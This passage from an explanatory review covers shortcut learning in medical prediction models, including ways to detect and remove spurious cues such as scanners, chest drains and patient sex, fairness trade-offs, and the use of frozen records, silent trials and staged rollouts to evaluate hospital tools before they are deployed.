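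The test can also mislead if the same generator produced some of the model's training images. The model may have learned to respond as expected to that generator's edits, and would then pass the test without relying any less on real cues. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* avoids this by using an independent generator for the test.

*PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that still detected medical devices in X-rays after an edit had removed them. The researchers suspect that it had learned to expect devices in patients with pleural effusion, and so used the disease as a cue for the device. Faint remains of the devices could also explain the detections.

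An unchanged prediction is also ambiguous, because the model may be using another cue. In an example from The Jerusalem Post, a dataset combines images from a cancer clinic, which often uses rulers, with images from a general skin clinic, which uses a different camera. If removing the ruler doesn't change the prediction, the model may still recognise the cancer clinic from the image quality.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

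Researchers can't easily edit a patient's age out of an X-ray, so they often test whether the model encodes age by training a simple classifier to predict it from the model's internal features. Tsue and colleagues used the features of a model trained to find cancer to tell American from British mammograms, with an AUROC of 0.872. But a model may encode information that doesn't affect its diagnosis.

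Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much information about age a model encoded to see whether anything else changed. They gave a model for pleural effusion a second output that predicts age. During training, a multiplier on the signal from this output made the shared layers retain more information about age or, if it was negative, discard it. They trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers with 5 random starting points each.

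For each model, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could estimate age from its features, and how much the model's error rates varied with the patient's age. They then calculated the correlation between the two across all models with an AUROC of at least 0.8. They repeated this after selecting the training patients to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion:

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
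|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Link removed | Close to none | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models that estimated age less accurately, and so had less information about it, treated patients of different ages more equally. The pattern was strongest where the researchers had made age a better cue, as expected if the test works.

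The experiment also shows why the information a model encodes is a poor measure of what it uses. Brown and colleagues compared models whose features could be used to estimate age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among patients with the same true diagnosis, the odds of a positive prediction changed by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of age in models trained on the balanced data, and by 47 percent in models trained on the data with the strengthened link.

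In another test, a skin model was worse at recognising acne in older patients. It encoded age strongly, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without. But the correlation between age encoding and unequal performance was −0.18 and not significant, so Brown and colleagues considered other causes, such as variation in how acne looks between patients. This is weak evidence against a shortcut, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they accepted as evidence of one in the original X-ray data.

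The method has a narrower target than the other tests because Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes performance less equal between groups without considerably improving it overall. It would therefore miss a cue that inflated everyone's score equally. The result also describes a family of models trained in a similar way, so it doesn't measure how much one finished model depends on the cue.

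### Heat maps and OSCAR

Heat maps can help researchers find possible cues they did not suspect in advance. If a map highlights a metal token far from the lungs, the token is worth testing further.

Heat maps are less useful for cues that have no location, such as contrast, or that overlap with the disease, as a chest drain can. They also show which parts of an image the model used, but not what information it used there. Experts have to review large numbers of them. Weng and colleagues point out that explanations of the same model can be unstable or compete with one another. In the side-marker experiment, the heat maps suggested heavy reliance on the markers, but the scores did not support this.

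*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turns heat maps into a statistical test called OSCAR. To find out whether a model that detects effusion relies on the patient's sex, the test compares it with two other models, one trained to detect effusion on data in which sex and effusion are unrelated, and one trained to predict sex.

They produce heat maps for all three models, divide each map into regions and rank the regions by importance. The median rank of each region across all test images gives one ranking per model. They then correlate the tested model's ranking with the sex model's, controlling for the balanced model's ranking. A high correlation means that the tested model differs from the balanced one by giving more importance to regions that reveal sex.

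In their chest X-ray experiment, 4,975 of the 5,000 training images with effusion came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men. The correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and just under 0.8 for another, and it moved towards zero as they added more men with effusion and women without it. For the first type of network, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex almost as well from the balanced model's features (AUROC 0.909) as from the biased model's (0.924). This supports Brown and colleagues' finding that a model may encode a cue without using it to make its predictions.

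OSCAR needs a record of each patient's sex and enough data to train a balanced model. The images must also line up, so that each region shows the same body part in every patient. Even then, two models may rely on the same region for different reasons, and the balanced model may not be free of shortcuts. The association in this experiment was far stronger than most real ones, so the test's results may be less clear on ordinary hospital data.

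### Estimating external performance without external data

A developer with data from only one hospital cannot run an external test. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate the result. They randomly rearrange the pixels within each image, or the words and letters within each text, and train a new model on the scrambled records. A doctor could not diagnose anything from them, but they preserve the overall distribution of brightness or letters. If the new model scores above 0.5, the researchers attribute the excess to cues from how hospitals collected the data and subtract it:

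estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − scrambled AUROC + 0.5

They tested the formula on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. These are some of the results, with small differences due to rounding:

| Training data | Internal | Scrambled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC chest X-rays, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, tested on MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
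| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the internal score was 0.20 above the external score, while the estimate was 0.04 below it. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average, but the estimate was still typically off by only about 0.05 in either direction. The formula helped most where the internal score was far too high. For CheXpert, the uncorrected score was closer to the external score than the estimate was.

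The scrambled model is a cue-only baseline, so it shows what can be predicted from the remaining information, not whether the original model uses it. The formula assumes that the original model gets the full benefit of this information and that none of it works at another hospital, but either assumption can be wrong. For instance, a scrambled electrocardiogram still shows how high the voltages are, and high voltages can be a real sign of an enlarged heart. This may be why the estimate for electrocardiograms was 0.18 too low. The scrambled model for electrocardiograms also scored 0.60 on scrambled data from elsewhere, the highest such result in the study, so some of what it learned also worked there.

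The estimate can also be too high, because scrambling destroys cues that depend on shape or position, and the formula then subtracts nothing for them. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that researchers who know the task well replace the scrambling with another change, such as masking the lungs in a pneumonia dataset.

### Choosing a test

Few researchers use any of these methods. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues' conclusion that most medical imaging studies neither test for shortcuts nor report on them comes from a search of papers published between 2010 and 2024. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues chose 37 of the 173 papers for detailed analysis of their methods for detecting or reducing shortcuts, so 37 out of 173 is not an estimate of how often ordinary studies run such tests. Software that combines several methods, such as *ShortKit-ML*, may make testing easier, but most tests still require someone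 to suspect the right cue:

| Test | Is the cue present? | Is it sufficient? | Does this model use it? | Must researchers name the cue first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Yes | Only suggests it | No | Yes |
| Cue-only baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training and testing without the relevant region | Yes, but not which cue | Yes | No | No |
| Masking the relevant region for a trained model | Yes, but not which cue | Yes, if the score stays high | Yes, if the score stays high | No |
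| Subgroups or a balanced test set | No | No | Strong evidence if the patients are otherwise alike | Yes |
| Counterfactual edit | No | No | Yes, if nothing else changes | Yes |
| Shortcut testing | Shows whether the model encodes it | No | Only for the training method, and only if it affects fairness | Yes |
| Heat map | Can suggest a visible cue | No | Weak evidence | No |
| OSCAR | No | No | Moderate evidence | Yes |
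| Scrambled records | Yes, if it survives scrambling | Yes | No | No |

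## Removing cues, and deciding which to remove

A detection test can show that a model uses a cue, but researchers still have to decide whether the model should use it. The decision is easy for a billing code that a coder adds after discharge, because the code doesn't exist yet when the model has to make its prediction. The scanner or ward is already recorded by then, so researchers have to judge whether its link with the outcome will last.

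### Which cues should go

It helps to ask whether the cue would still predict the outcome at another hospital, next year, and after clinicians begin to act on the model's output:

| Cue | At another hospital | Next year | After clinicians act on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner model | Probably not | Only until the hospital replaces the machine | Probably |
| Ward | Only if the hospital assigns patients in a similar way | Usually | Perhaps not, if staff use the score to move patients |
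| Asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia | Only if asthma patients get the same intensive care | Probably | No, if staff send these patients home |
| Patient's age | Usually | Yes | Usually |

The ward is the hardest of these cues to decide whether to remove. It may carry information missing from the rest of the record, for instance when a nurse had a patient moved to closer observation because of an impression nobody wrote down. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients on an observation ward get worse, compared with 18 of the 900 on ordinary wards. A model that ignores the ward would give the same risk to two patients with the same test results on different wards, even if their real risks differ. A manager planning tomorrow's staffing would want the more accurate estimate that uses the ward.

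On the other hand, doctors already know which ward a patient is on, so a risk score that mostly reflects the ward adds little to what they know. Using the model can also change the link between ward and emergencies. If staff start moving patients with high scores to the observation ward, a patient's ward will partly reflect the model's earlier output, and the model may then raise that patient's score again. Closer care on that ward may also prevent some of the emergencies that made the ward predictive.

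A hospital can keep the ward as an input and stop it from inflating the measured performance by calculating the AUROC within each ward. A hospital that builds a model for its own use and checks it regularly can keep a cue that fails only at other hospitals. The decision to remove a cue also depends on the model's purpose, as it did for antibiotic orders and sepsis.

### Cropping and rebalancing

The simplest remedy is to cut the cue out of the record. Covering the side markers on bone X-rays did this without lowering the AUROC. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a more thorough pipeline for pneumonia by Ben Ahmed and colleagues. It standardises the X-rays, crops them to the relevant region and rotates them, which significantly reduced the influence of cues in tests on internal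 and external data. But someone has to know which region matters and which cues to expect, and cropping cannot remove contrast or grain that runs through the lungs.

Rebalancing changes how often a model is trained on each kind of record, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Suppose half the patients in a dataset have a disease, half are men, and sex matches the diagnosis in 95 percent of the images. Each of the two common combinations then makes up 47.5 percent of the data, and each of the two rare ones makes up 2.5 percent. Balancing them by repetition requires showing the model each rare image 19 times as often as each common one, and the model may then memorise those few patients. Image editors such as *RoentMod* could supply more examples of the rare combinations, if the edits change nothing else.

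### Separating the disease from the cue

Other methods change what the model learns. In adversarial training, one part of the network predicts the disease while another tries to predict the cue from the same internal features. Training minimises

disease error − λ × cue error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Features that reveal the cue make the second error small and so raise the total.

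Another approach splits the features into a set *z*₁ for the disease and a set *z*₂ for the cue, then penalises any statistical dependence *D* between them:

average error on both predictions + λ × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂).

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared adversarial training with three versions of the second approach. One version measured dependence by distance correlation, another by mutual information, and the third by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of the two sets of features. They tested each method with and without rebalancing.

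They used three datasets: handwritten digits with line thickness as the cue, chest X-rays with fluid around the lung as the disease and sex as the cue, and eye scans with deposits called drusen as the disease and an artificial image filter as the cue. In each, the cue matched the label in 95 percent of the training images. The hardest test reversed this link. The table gives the results for the medical datasets. The third column shows how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the disease features, where guessing gives 50 percent:

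| Method | AUROC, X-rays, link reversed | AUROC, eye scans, link reversed | Sex identified, X-rays | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
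| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 min |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 min |
| Mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 min |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, but on the X-rays rebalancing alone did practically as well, since its score of 0.84 varied by about 0.05 between training runs. The combination's advantage was clearer on the eye scans, where the cue was artificial. Mutual information worked without rebalancing but took much longer to train, which could matter for networks larger than the small ones in this study.

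The corrections did not reduce ordinary performance. On the standard X-ray test set, where sex and disease had little connection, rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. But the benefit depends on how strongly the cue and the label are linked in training. For the digits, no method helped much until the cue matched the label in more than 85 percent of the images. For the X-rays, several methods helped even when the link was weaker.

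The eye scans are another sign that a model may encode a cue without relying on it. After rebalancing with mean discrepancy, a classifier could detect the filter from the disease features 96 percent of the time, but the AUROC for disease was still 0.93 when the link between filter and disease was reversed.

### Learning from a teacher that has not seen the cue

All of these corrections need a record of the cue for every training image. Boland and colleagues reduce this burden by training a "specialist teacher" on a small set of images without the cue. A second network, the student, then learns from the large contaminated dataset. Training penalizes the student for wrong answers, as usual, and also for predictions that differ from the teacher's. These include predictions from the intermediate layers as well as the final answer, because some cues influence a network at an early stage.

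They tested this on 2,914 chest X-rays, half of them with a collapsed lung. The teacher learned from a fifth of the images. In the rest, they added a cue to every image of one class: faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a square that moved around. In the test images, the cue was equally common with and without the disease:

| Cue | AUROC, trained without the cue | AUROC, no correction | AUROC, CutMix | AUROC, with teacher |
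|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fixed square | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Moving square | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another. It works well against a moving square but hardly at all against noise, which covers the whole image. The teacher helped against both cues. Its students scored 0.73 to 0.76 on X-rays from another hospital, about the same as a network trained without any cue. When the student copied only the teacher's final answers, its scores in the main test fell to between 0.61 and 0.68.

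The student network still relied somewhat on the noise, which its good AUROC did not show. The share of collapsed lungs it detected differed by 38 percentage points between images with and without noise, compared with 13 points for the network trained on clean images.

The teacher can be trained on few images, but they must be free of cues. On skin photographs, a teacher trained on only 56 images greatly reduced the student's reliance on the cue. On the X-rays, performance dropped when noise or a fixed square appeared in 5 percent of the teacher's positive images, although a moving square did little harm even at 15 percent. Boland and colleagues therefore advise removing the most obvious cues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

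Their main tables compare the student with other methods but not with the teacher, so they do not show how much the student gained from the larger dataset. The other methods also had no clean images to learn from. All the cues were artificial, including the subtle changes in brain shape in a further test on simulated scans, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on the cues in a hospital's own data.

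### Correcting the score instead of the model

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, correct a trained network's output without changing the network. They used X-rays in which 75 percent of patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, compared with 25 percent of other patients. When the two groups are the same size, a model learns that a collapsed lung is present in 75 percent of images with a drain and 25 percent of images without one.

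Kina and Petersen's correction adjusts the scores as if the disease were equally common in both groups. At a common rate of 50 percent, this means dividing the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for the rest. For a patient with a drain, a score of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, which become 0.5, or a score of 0.33. For a patient without a drain, a score of 0.40 rises to 0.67. In practice, they fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation data.

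They tested it on images where only patients without the disease have a drain, which makes the drain misleading. The AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. On images where only patients with the disease have a drain, the AUROC fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped identify the disease. The harmonic mean of the two scores was 0.73, compared with 0.56 after retraining the network's last layer on balanced data. The network had evidently learned to recognize some signs of the disease as well as the drain.

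However, these tests only compare patients who have a drain with patients who don't. An increasing correction curve cannot change the order of patients within either group. A hospital that screens only patients without drains would therefore get the same ranking as before, though the number of patients above a fixed threshold would change. Using the method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The test is small, with about 50 images in each half, and most of the drain labels came from a classifier rather than a radiologist.

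With MedSigLIP, a larger pretrained model, the corrected AUROC was 0.87 in cases where the drain is misleading and 0.76 in cases where it is helpful. This reversal suggests that the method can overcorrect.

### Cues that nobody has listed

According to *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*, existing methods assume that researchers know the possible cues beforehand or can find them with tools such as heat maps. Newer work tries to automate the search. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, for example, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automatically identified unwanted features inside a chest X-ray model and trained it not to rely on them.

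Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found this in everyday photographs, which often contain several cues, such as background and texture. Once the easiest cue is gone, the model probably learns to use the next easiest. Müller and Berens cite DeGrave and colleagues for the same warning about COVID-19 X-rays. Boland and colleagues' method remained effective with two artificial cues at once, but their teacher model had been trained without either.

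For the same reason, a model that scores just as well after a cue is removed may still rely on other shortcuts. In the two-hospital example, a model that could no longer see a hospital's metal token might recognise the hospital by image contrast instead and keep its AUROC of 0.78. Similarly, removing the giveaway phrases from court judgments before retraining may leave subtler signs of hindsight in the text.

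### Race and sex

According to *Drop the shortcuts*, Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that software can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with exceptional accuracy. Achara and colleagues add that software can do this with several kinds of medical image, even where experts cannot see any sign of race. People cannot crop out a cue they cannot see, but *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering images during training made race harder to detect and improved fairness between groups.

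Whether a model should ignore a patient's sex or race depends on the disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that sex is a direct cause of differences in breast cancer risk, so a model should rely on it as much as its true effect warrants. Race may stand in for living conditions that affect health, and this link can change between places and over time. They leave it to those who deploy a model to decide whether it may use race this way.

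Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four tasks such as detecting an enlarged heart. They measured how well each model's features revealed age, race, sex, or race and sex together, and how much its error rates differed between groups. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations the researchers highlight. Without correction, error rates for the oldest and youngest adults could differ by up to 30 percentage points.

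Rebalancing and adversarial training could close much of this gap on X-rays from the same hospital with little loss of AUROC. But the models that were fairest in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and patient group, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness on outside data was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It was at least 0.5 in the other eight, so the benefit carried over in about half the cases.

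A model can become unfair at a new hospital. An uncorrected model from Stanford classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate, but on the Boston X-rays this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model without outside data. Choosing the model that encoded the least about patients' age, race or sex led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training gave the best average result. These findings seem to favour removing as much of this demographic information as possible.

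Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue against removing cues completely. Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women. A perfect model would flag 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women. If the model's features had the same distribution in both groups, it would have to flag the same share of each, say 15 percent. It would then miss at least 50 sick men and raise at least 50 false alarms among women. For any model with this constraint, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 10 percentage points.

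A less drastic correction makes the features alike for men and women who have the disease, and separately for men and women who do not. The model can then flag more men if more men are ill. But if the disease is typically more severe in one sex, the correction can hide that difference.

Parikh and colleagues tested both corrections on five non-medical datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the X-rays, they removed half of the women with the disease to make it less common among women. These are the results for fluid in the lungs:

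| | No correction | Features alike overall | Features alike within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the disease | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC for predicting sex from the features | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in error rates between the sexes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in calibration between the sexes | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last row compares the sexes on how far the average predicted risk was from the actual rate. Both corrections widened the gap between the sexes. Yang and colleagues had also found that fairer error rates tended to come with larger differences in calibration.

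The X-ray results only partly support the argument against complete removal. Making the features alike overall should have widened the gap in error rates. It did so on a Dutch census dataset, from 0.05 to 0.31, but it narrowed the gap on the X-rays. Sex was still partly detectable there after the correction, so the correction had not fully worked. Parikh and colleagues suspect the same is true of earlier studies that found a benefit. They recommend removing only the information that accurate and fair prediction doesn't need. Some of that information may be technical. In a 2024 study they cite, by Lotter, X-ray settings influenced how well software recognised race.

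This may also explain why adversarial training did well in Yang and colleagues' external tests, if it reduced the information without eliminating it. Parikh and colleagues did not test their models at other hospitals, but they changed how common the outcome was in each group. The error-rate gap stayed small when the features were alike within each diagnosis (0.05 before the change and 0.03 after). A new hospital would usually also differ in its scanners, patients and labels, and the method offers no guarantee against those changes.

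## Testing a system as it will be used

Hospitals and courts that buy a prediction tool usually cannot retrain it, and the vendor may not explain how it works. They can still test it under the conditions in which their staff would use it:

1. Fix the moment at which staff would read the output, and freeze the record there.
2. List every input with the time it becomes available.
3. Score separately the cases in which the people involved do not yet know or suspect the answer.
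4. Compare the tool with what staff achieve without it.
5. Test it at the site of use.
6. Run it silently on live data.
7. Switch it on in a controlled way and measure outcomes.
8. Keep monitoring it.

The first three steps need only old records, so a buyer can reject a poor tool before paying for the remaining steps. A regulator can ask the manufacturer for the same evidence.

### Freezing the record

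Consider an invented tool that runs at 8 a.m. each day and estimates every ward patient's risk of moving to intensive care within 24 hours. To test it on old records, the hospital keeps only what its database held at 8 a.m. on the day in question:

| Input | When it happened | When the database had it | Fair at 8 a.m.? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 6:00 | 6:20 | Yes |
| Blood test | Sample taken at 6:00 | 9:10 | No |
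| Doctor's note | Begun at 7:30 | Finished at 13:00 | Only the text saved by 8:00 |
| Request for an intensive-care review | 7:40 | 7:40 | Yes, but it shows that a doctor is already worried |
| Diagnosis codes | During the stay | After discharge | No |

Checking only the second column would not have excluded the blood test. Albu and colleagues call this a temporal leak. They also explain that once the tool is live, a hospital has to extract and prepare the data in exactly the same way, usually by reusing the same code. Otherwise, the tool that was evaluated differs from the one staff will use.

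Limiting the record to what was known at the time also matters when testing language models. *From Hindsight to Foresight* tested ten models on 63 to 92 cases each. Their average accuracy was 91.0 percent when they received the complete case and 74.2 percent when they had to gather the facts as they went.

A court service could set the prediction time to the day after the employer files its response to a claim. The frozen record would then contain the claim form and the response, but nothing a judge wrote later.

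### Cases that staff have not yet recognised

The hospital tests the tool on 100 patients a day for 100 days, which makes 10,000 assessments. It separates patients for whom a doctor had already requested an intensive-care review from all the others:

| | Review already requested | No request yet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers within 24 hours | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Transfers the tool flagged | 108 (90%) | 24 (30%) | 132 (66%) |
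| Assessments without a transfer | 300 | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| False alarms | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 31% | 3% | 12% |

The tool finds 30 percent of transfers among patients whom nobody has referred yet, the group for whom a warning is most useful. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that it finds two thirds of transfers overall.

The staff may already know that even those patients are at risk, because a nurse can be worried without putting anything in the record. The hospital therefore asks the senior nurse to list, just before 8 a.m. each day, the eight unreferred patients who seem most at risk, which is about as many as the tool flags. Over another 100 days with the same numbers, the nurses list 28 of the 80 transfers and the tool flags 24, with 14 identified by both.

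The nurses did slightly better, but the tool found 10 patients they had missed. If 500 of its flags were for patients not on the lists, staff would have to check 50 extra patients to find each of those 10. This figure is more useful to the hospital than the AUROC because it measures what the tool would add and how much work it would cause.

It is also worthwhile to compare an AI system with a simple program. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system of language-model agents that searches cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs. A list of 779 search terms did as well as some of the language models they tried at detecting whether a side effect was present, but it could not grade how severe the side effect was.

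### Why results from other hospitals are not enough

An external test can expose a cue that exists only where the developer collected the data. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 such studies of Epic's prediction tools. The studies covered more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, although some of them counted hospital stays. Five tools had at least two studies:

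| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Patel and colleagues emphasise that three tools fell short of the ranges Epic had reported. The shortfall for readmission is small, because the pooled confidence interval ends at 0.73, where Epic's range begins. The variation between sites matters more to a buyer. At least 93 percent of the variation in each tool's results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how a tool will perform at any one hospital.

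The review did not test for shortcut cues, and the differences have other possible causes. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index included only cancer patients, whose risks are more alike and so harder to rank. In the third, which covered older adults in general, the AUROC was 0.82. Studies with disappointing results may also be less likely to be published, which would make the pooled figures too high.

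Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. It added that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that it, like the review, advises them to do so. Wong and colleagues' external tests of the newer model found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in agreement with the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests.

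A more basic limit of external tests is that they cannot expose a cue that other hospitals share, such as the blood cultures that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The pooled sepsis figure does not correct for this. For one Michigan study, it uses the AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, rather than the 0.47 for predictions made before doctors placed their first relevant order.

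Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke Health on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of another health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, which is strong evidence that the model works on other hospitals' records. To find out whether it also warns doctors of sepsis they do not already suspect, a hospital would have to look at the scores the model gave before doctors ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis.

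Alert thresholds may not carry over between hospitals either. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the new sepsis model caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss most cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. A model can miss most cases even when its AUROC is good. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score in three health systems and found an AUROC of 0.815, but the score identified very few of the patients who came to harm.

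### Running the system silently

*STEP* (2026) describes a silent trial as running a frozen AI system on live data in its intended setting while hiding its predictions from clinicians. The patients are new, their outcomes are still unknown, and the system receives only what the hospital's software delivers at that moment. Codes and doctors' notes added later cannot reach the system because they do not exist yet. Orders and other signs that clinicians suspect a condition still reach it, so the hospital still has to separate cases that clinicians have already recognised from those they have not.

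A silent trial can reveal problems that testing during development missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two separate silent datasets.

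The side of the kidney and the image format should make little difference to a model that recognises a blockage. The collapse is therefore consistent with the model relying on a cue, although an unfamiliar format can also garble the input. The hospital discovered the failure before any doctor had acted on a prediction.

Silent trials of language models are rarer. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of 46 papers on language software for emergency departments, found only one that collected its data alongside live care and none that reported clinical use there.

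Gallifant and colleagues ran their system silently for three months in 2025. On 263 old notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects had been 0.92. On 884 new notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The scores on new notes also cover two other tasks, recording whether the doctor blamed the treatment and how certain the doctor was. The system had scored at least 0.92 on those tasks with the old notes, so including them does not explain the drop.

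The comparison is still inexact, because the two tests averaged the scores differently and F1 tends to fall when positive cases are rarer. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in patients and in how doctors write notes. Hindsight is not a problem for this task, since the system is supposed to find what doctors have written.

When live results are worse, the hospital needs to know whether the model or the data connection is at fault. AMIA (2026), the American association for medical informatics, describes a framework called CTIPM that compares the live model with the original version on a researcher's computer. It separates differences caused by records that keep changing from those caused by programmers translating the model incorrectly. Splitting the results by month also helps. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric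 cardiology*, researchers ran a model for six months on 1,052 children's admissions, stored its predictions without showing them to clinicians, and summarised the results by month.

A silent trial needs a reliable answer to compare with each prediction, and many lack one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a project called CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

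In the invented hospital, staff learn from the silent trial that on many days nurses enter the morning blood pressures after 8 a.m. The archive had shown when the pressures were measured, not when they were entered. The hospital moves the model's run to 9 a.m., changes the prediction time in its test to match, and repeats the silent trial on new patients.

A court service could store its forecasts in the same way until the tribunals decide, though that might take a year or more.

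### Measuring what changes

Staff do not see the tool's output during a silent run, so it cannot help them. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, such a run can measure accuracy and technical reliability but cannot directly show a reduction in workload or reporting time. To measure those effects, some staff have to use the tool while others work without it.

Gallifant and colleagues did this with 17 research staff, who reviewed 20 notes between them, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. The odds that a reviewer's answers completely matched the reference rose by 45 percent, although the confidence interval runs from 1 to 108 percent. The accuracy of the severity grades did not change significantly. Reviewers also agreed with each other far more often when they had help, but people who see the same suggestion tend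 to agree even when it is wrong.

Before-and-after comparisons of a system's effect on patients are common but easy to misread. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a model that was less accurate in two children's emergency departments than its vendor had reported. After the alerts began, the average time to antibiotics for children with sepsis fell from 112 minutes to 102, and they received fluids about 17 minutes sooner.

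The death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6 percent (45 of 741) to about 5 percent (52 of 1,114; the paper reports 4 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. The departments also recorded sepsis more often after the alerts began, so extra mild cases may explain some of the fall. Across all visits, deaths from recorded sepsis went from 1.7 per 10,000 before the alerts to 1.6 after, so there is little sign that the alerts affected deaths.

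The invented hospital avoids this problem by introducing the tool ward by ward in random order. It compares wards with and without the tool over the same weeks, counting deaths and cardiac arrests among all their patients. It does not use transfers to intensive care as the main outcome, because the alerts may change which patients doctors transfer.

### How alerts change the records

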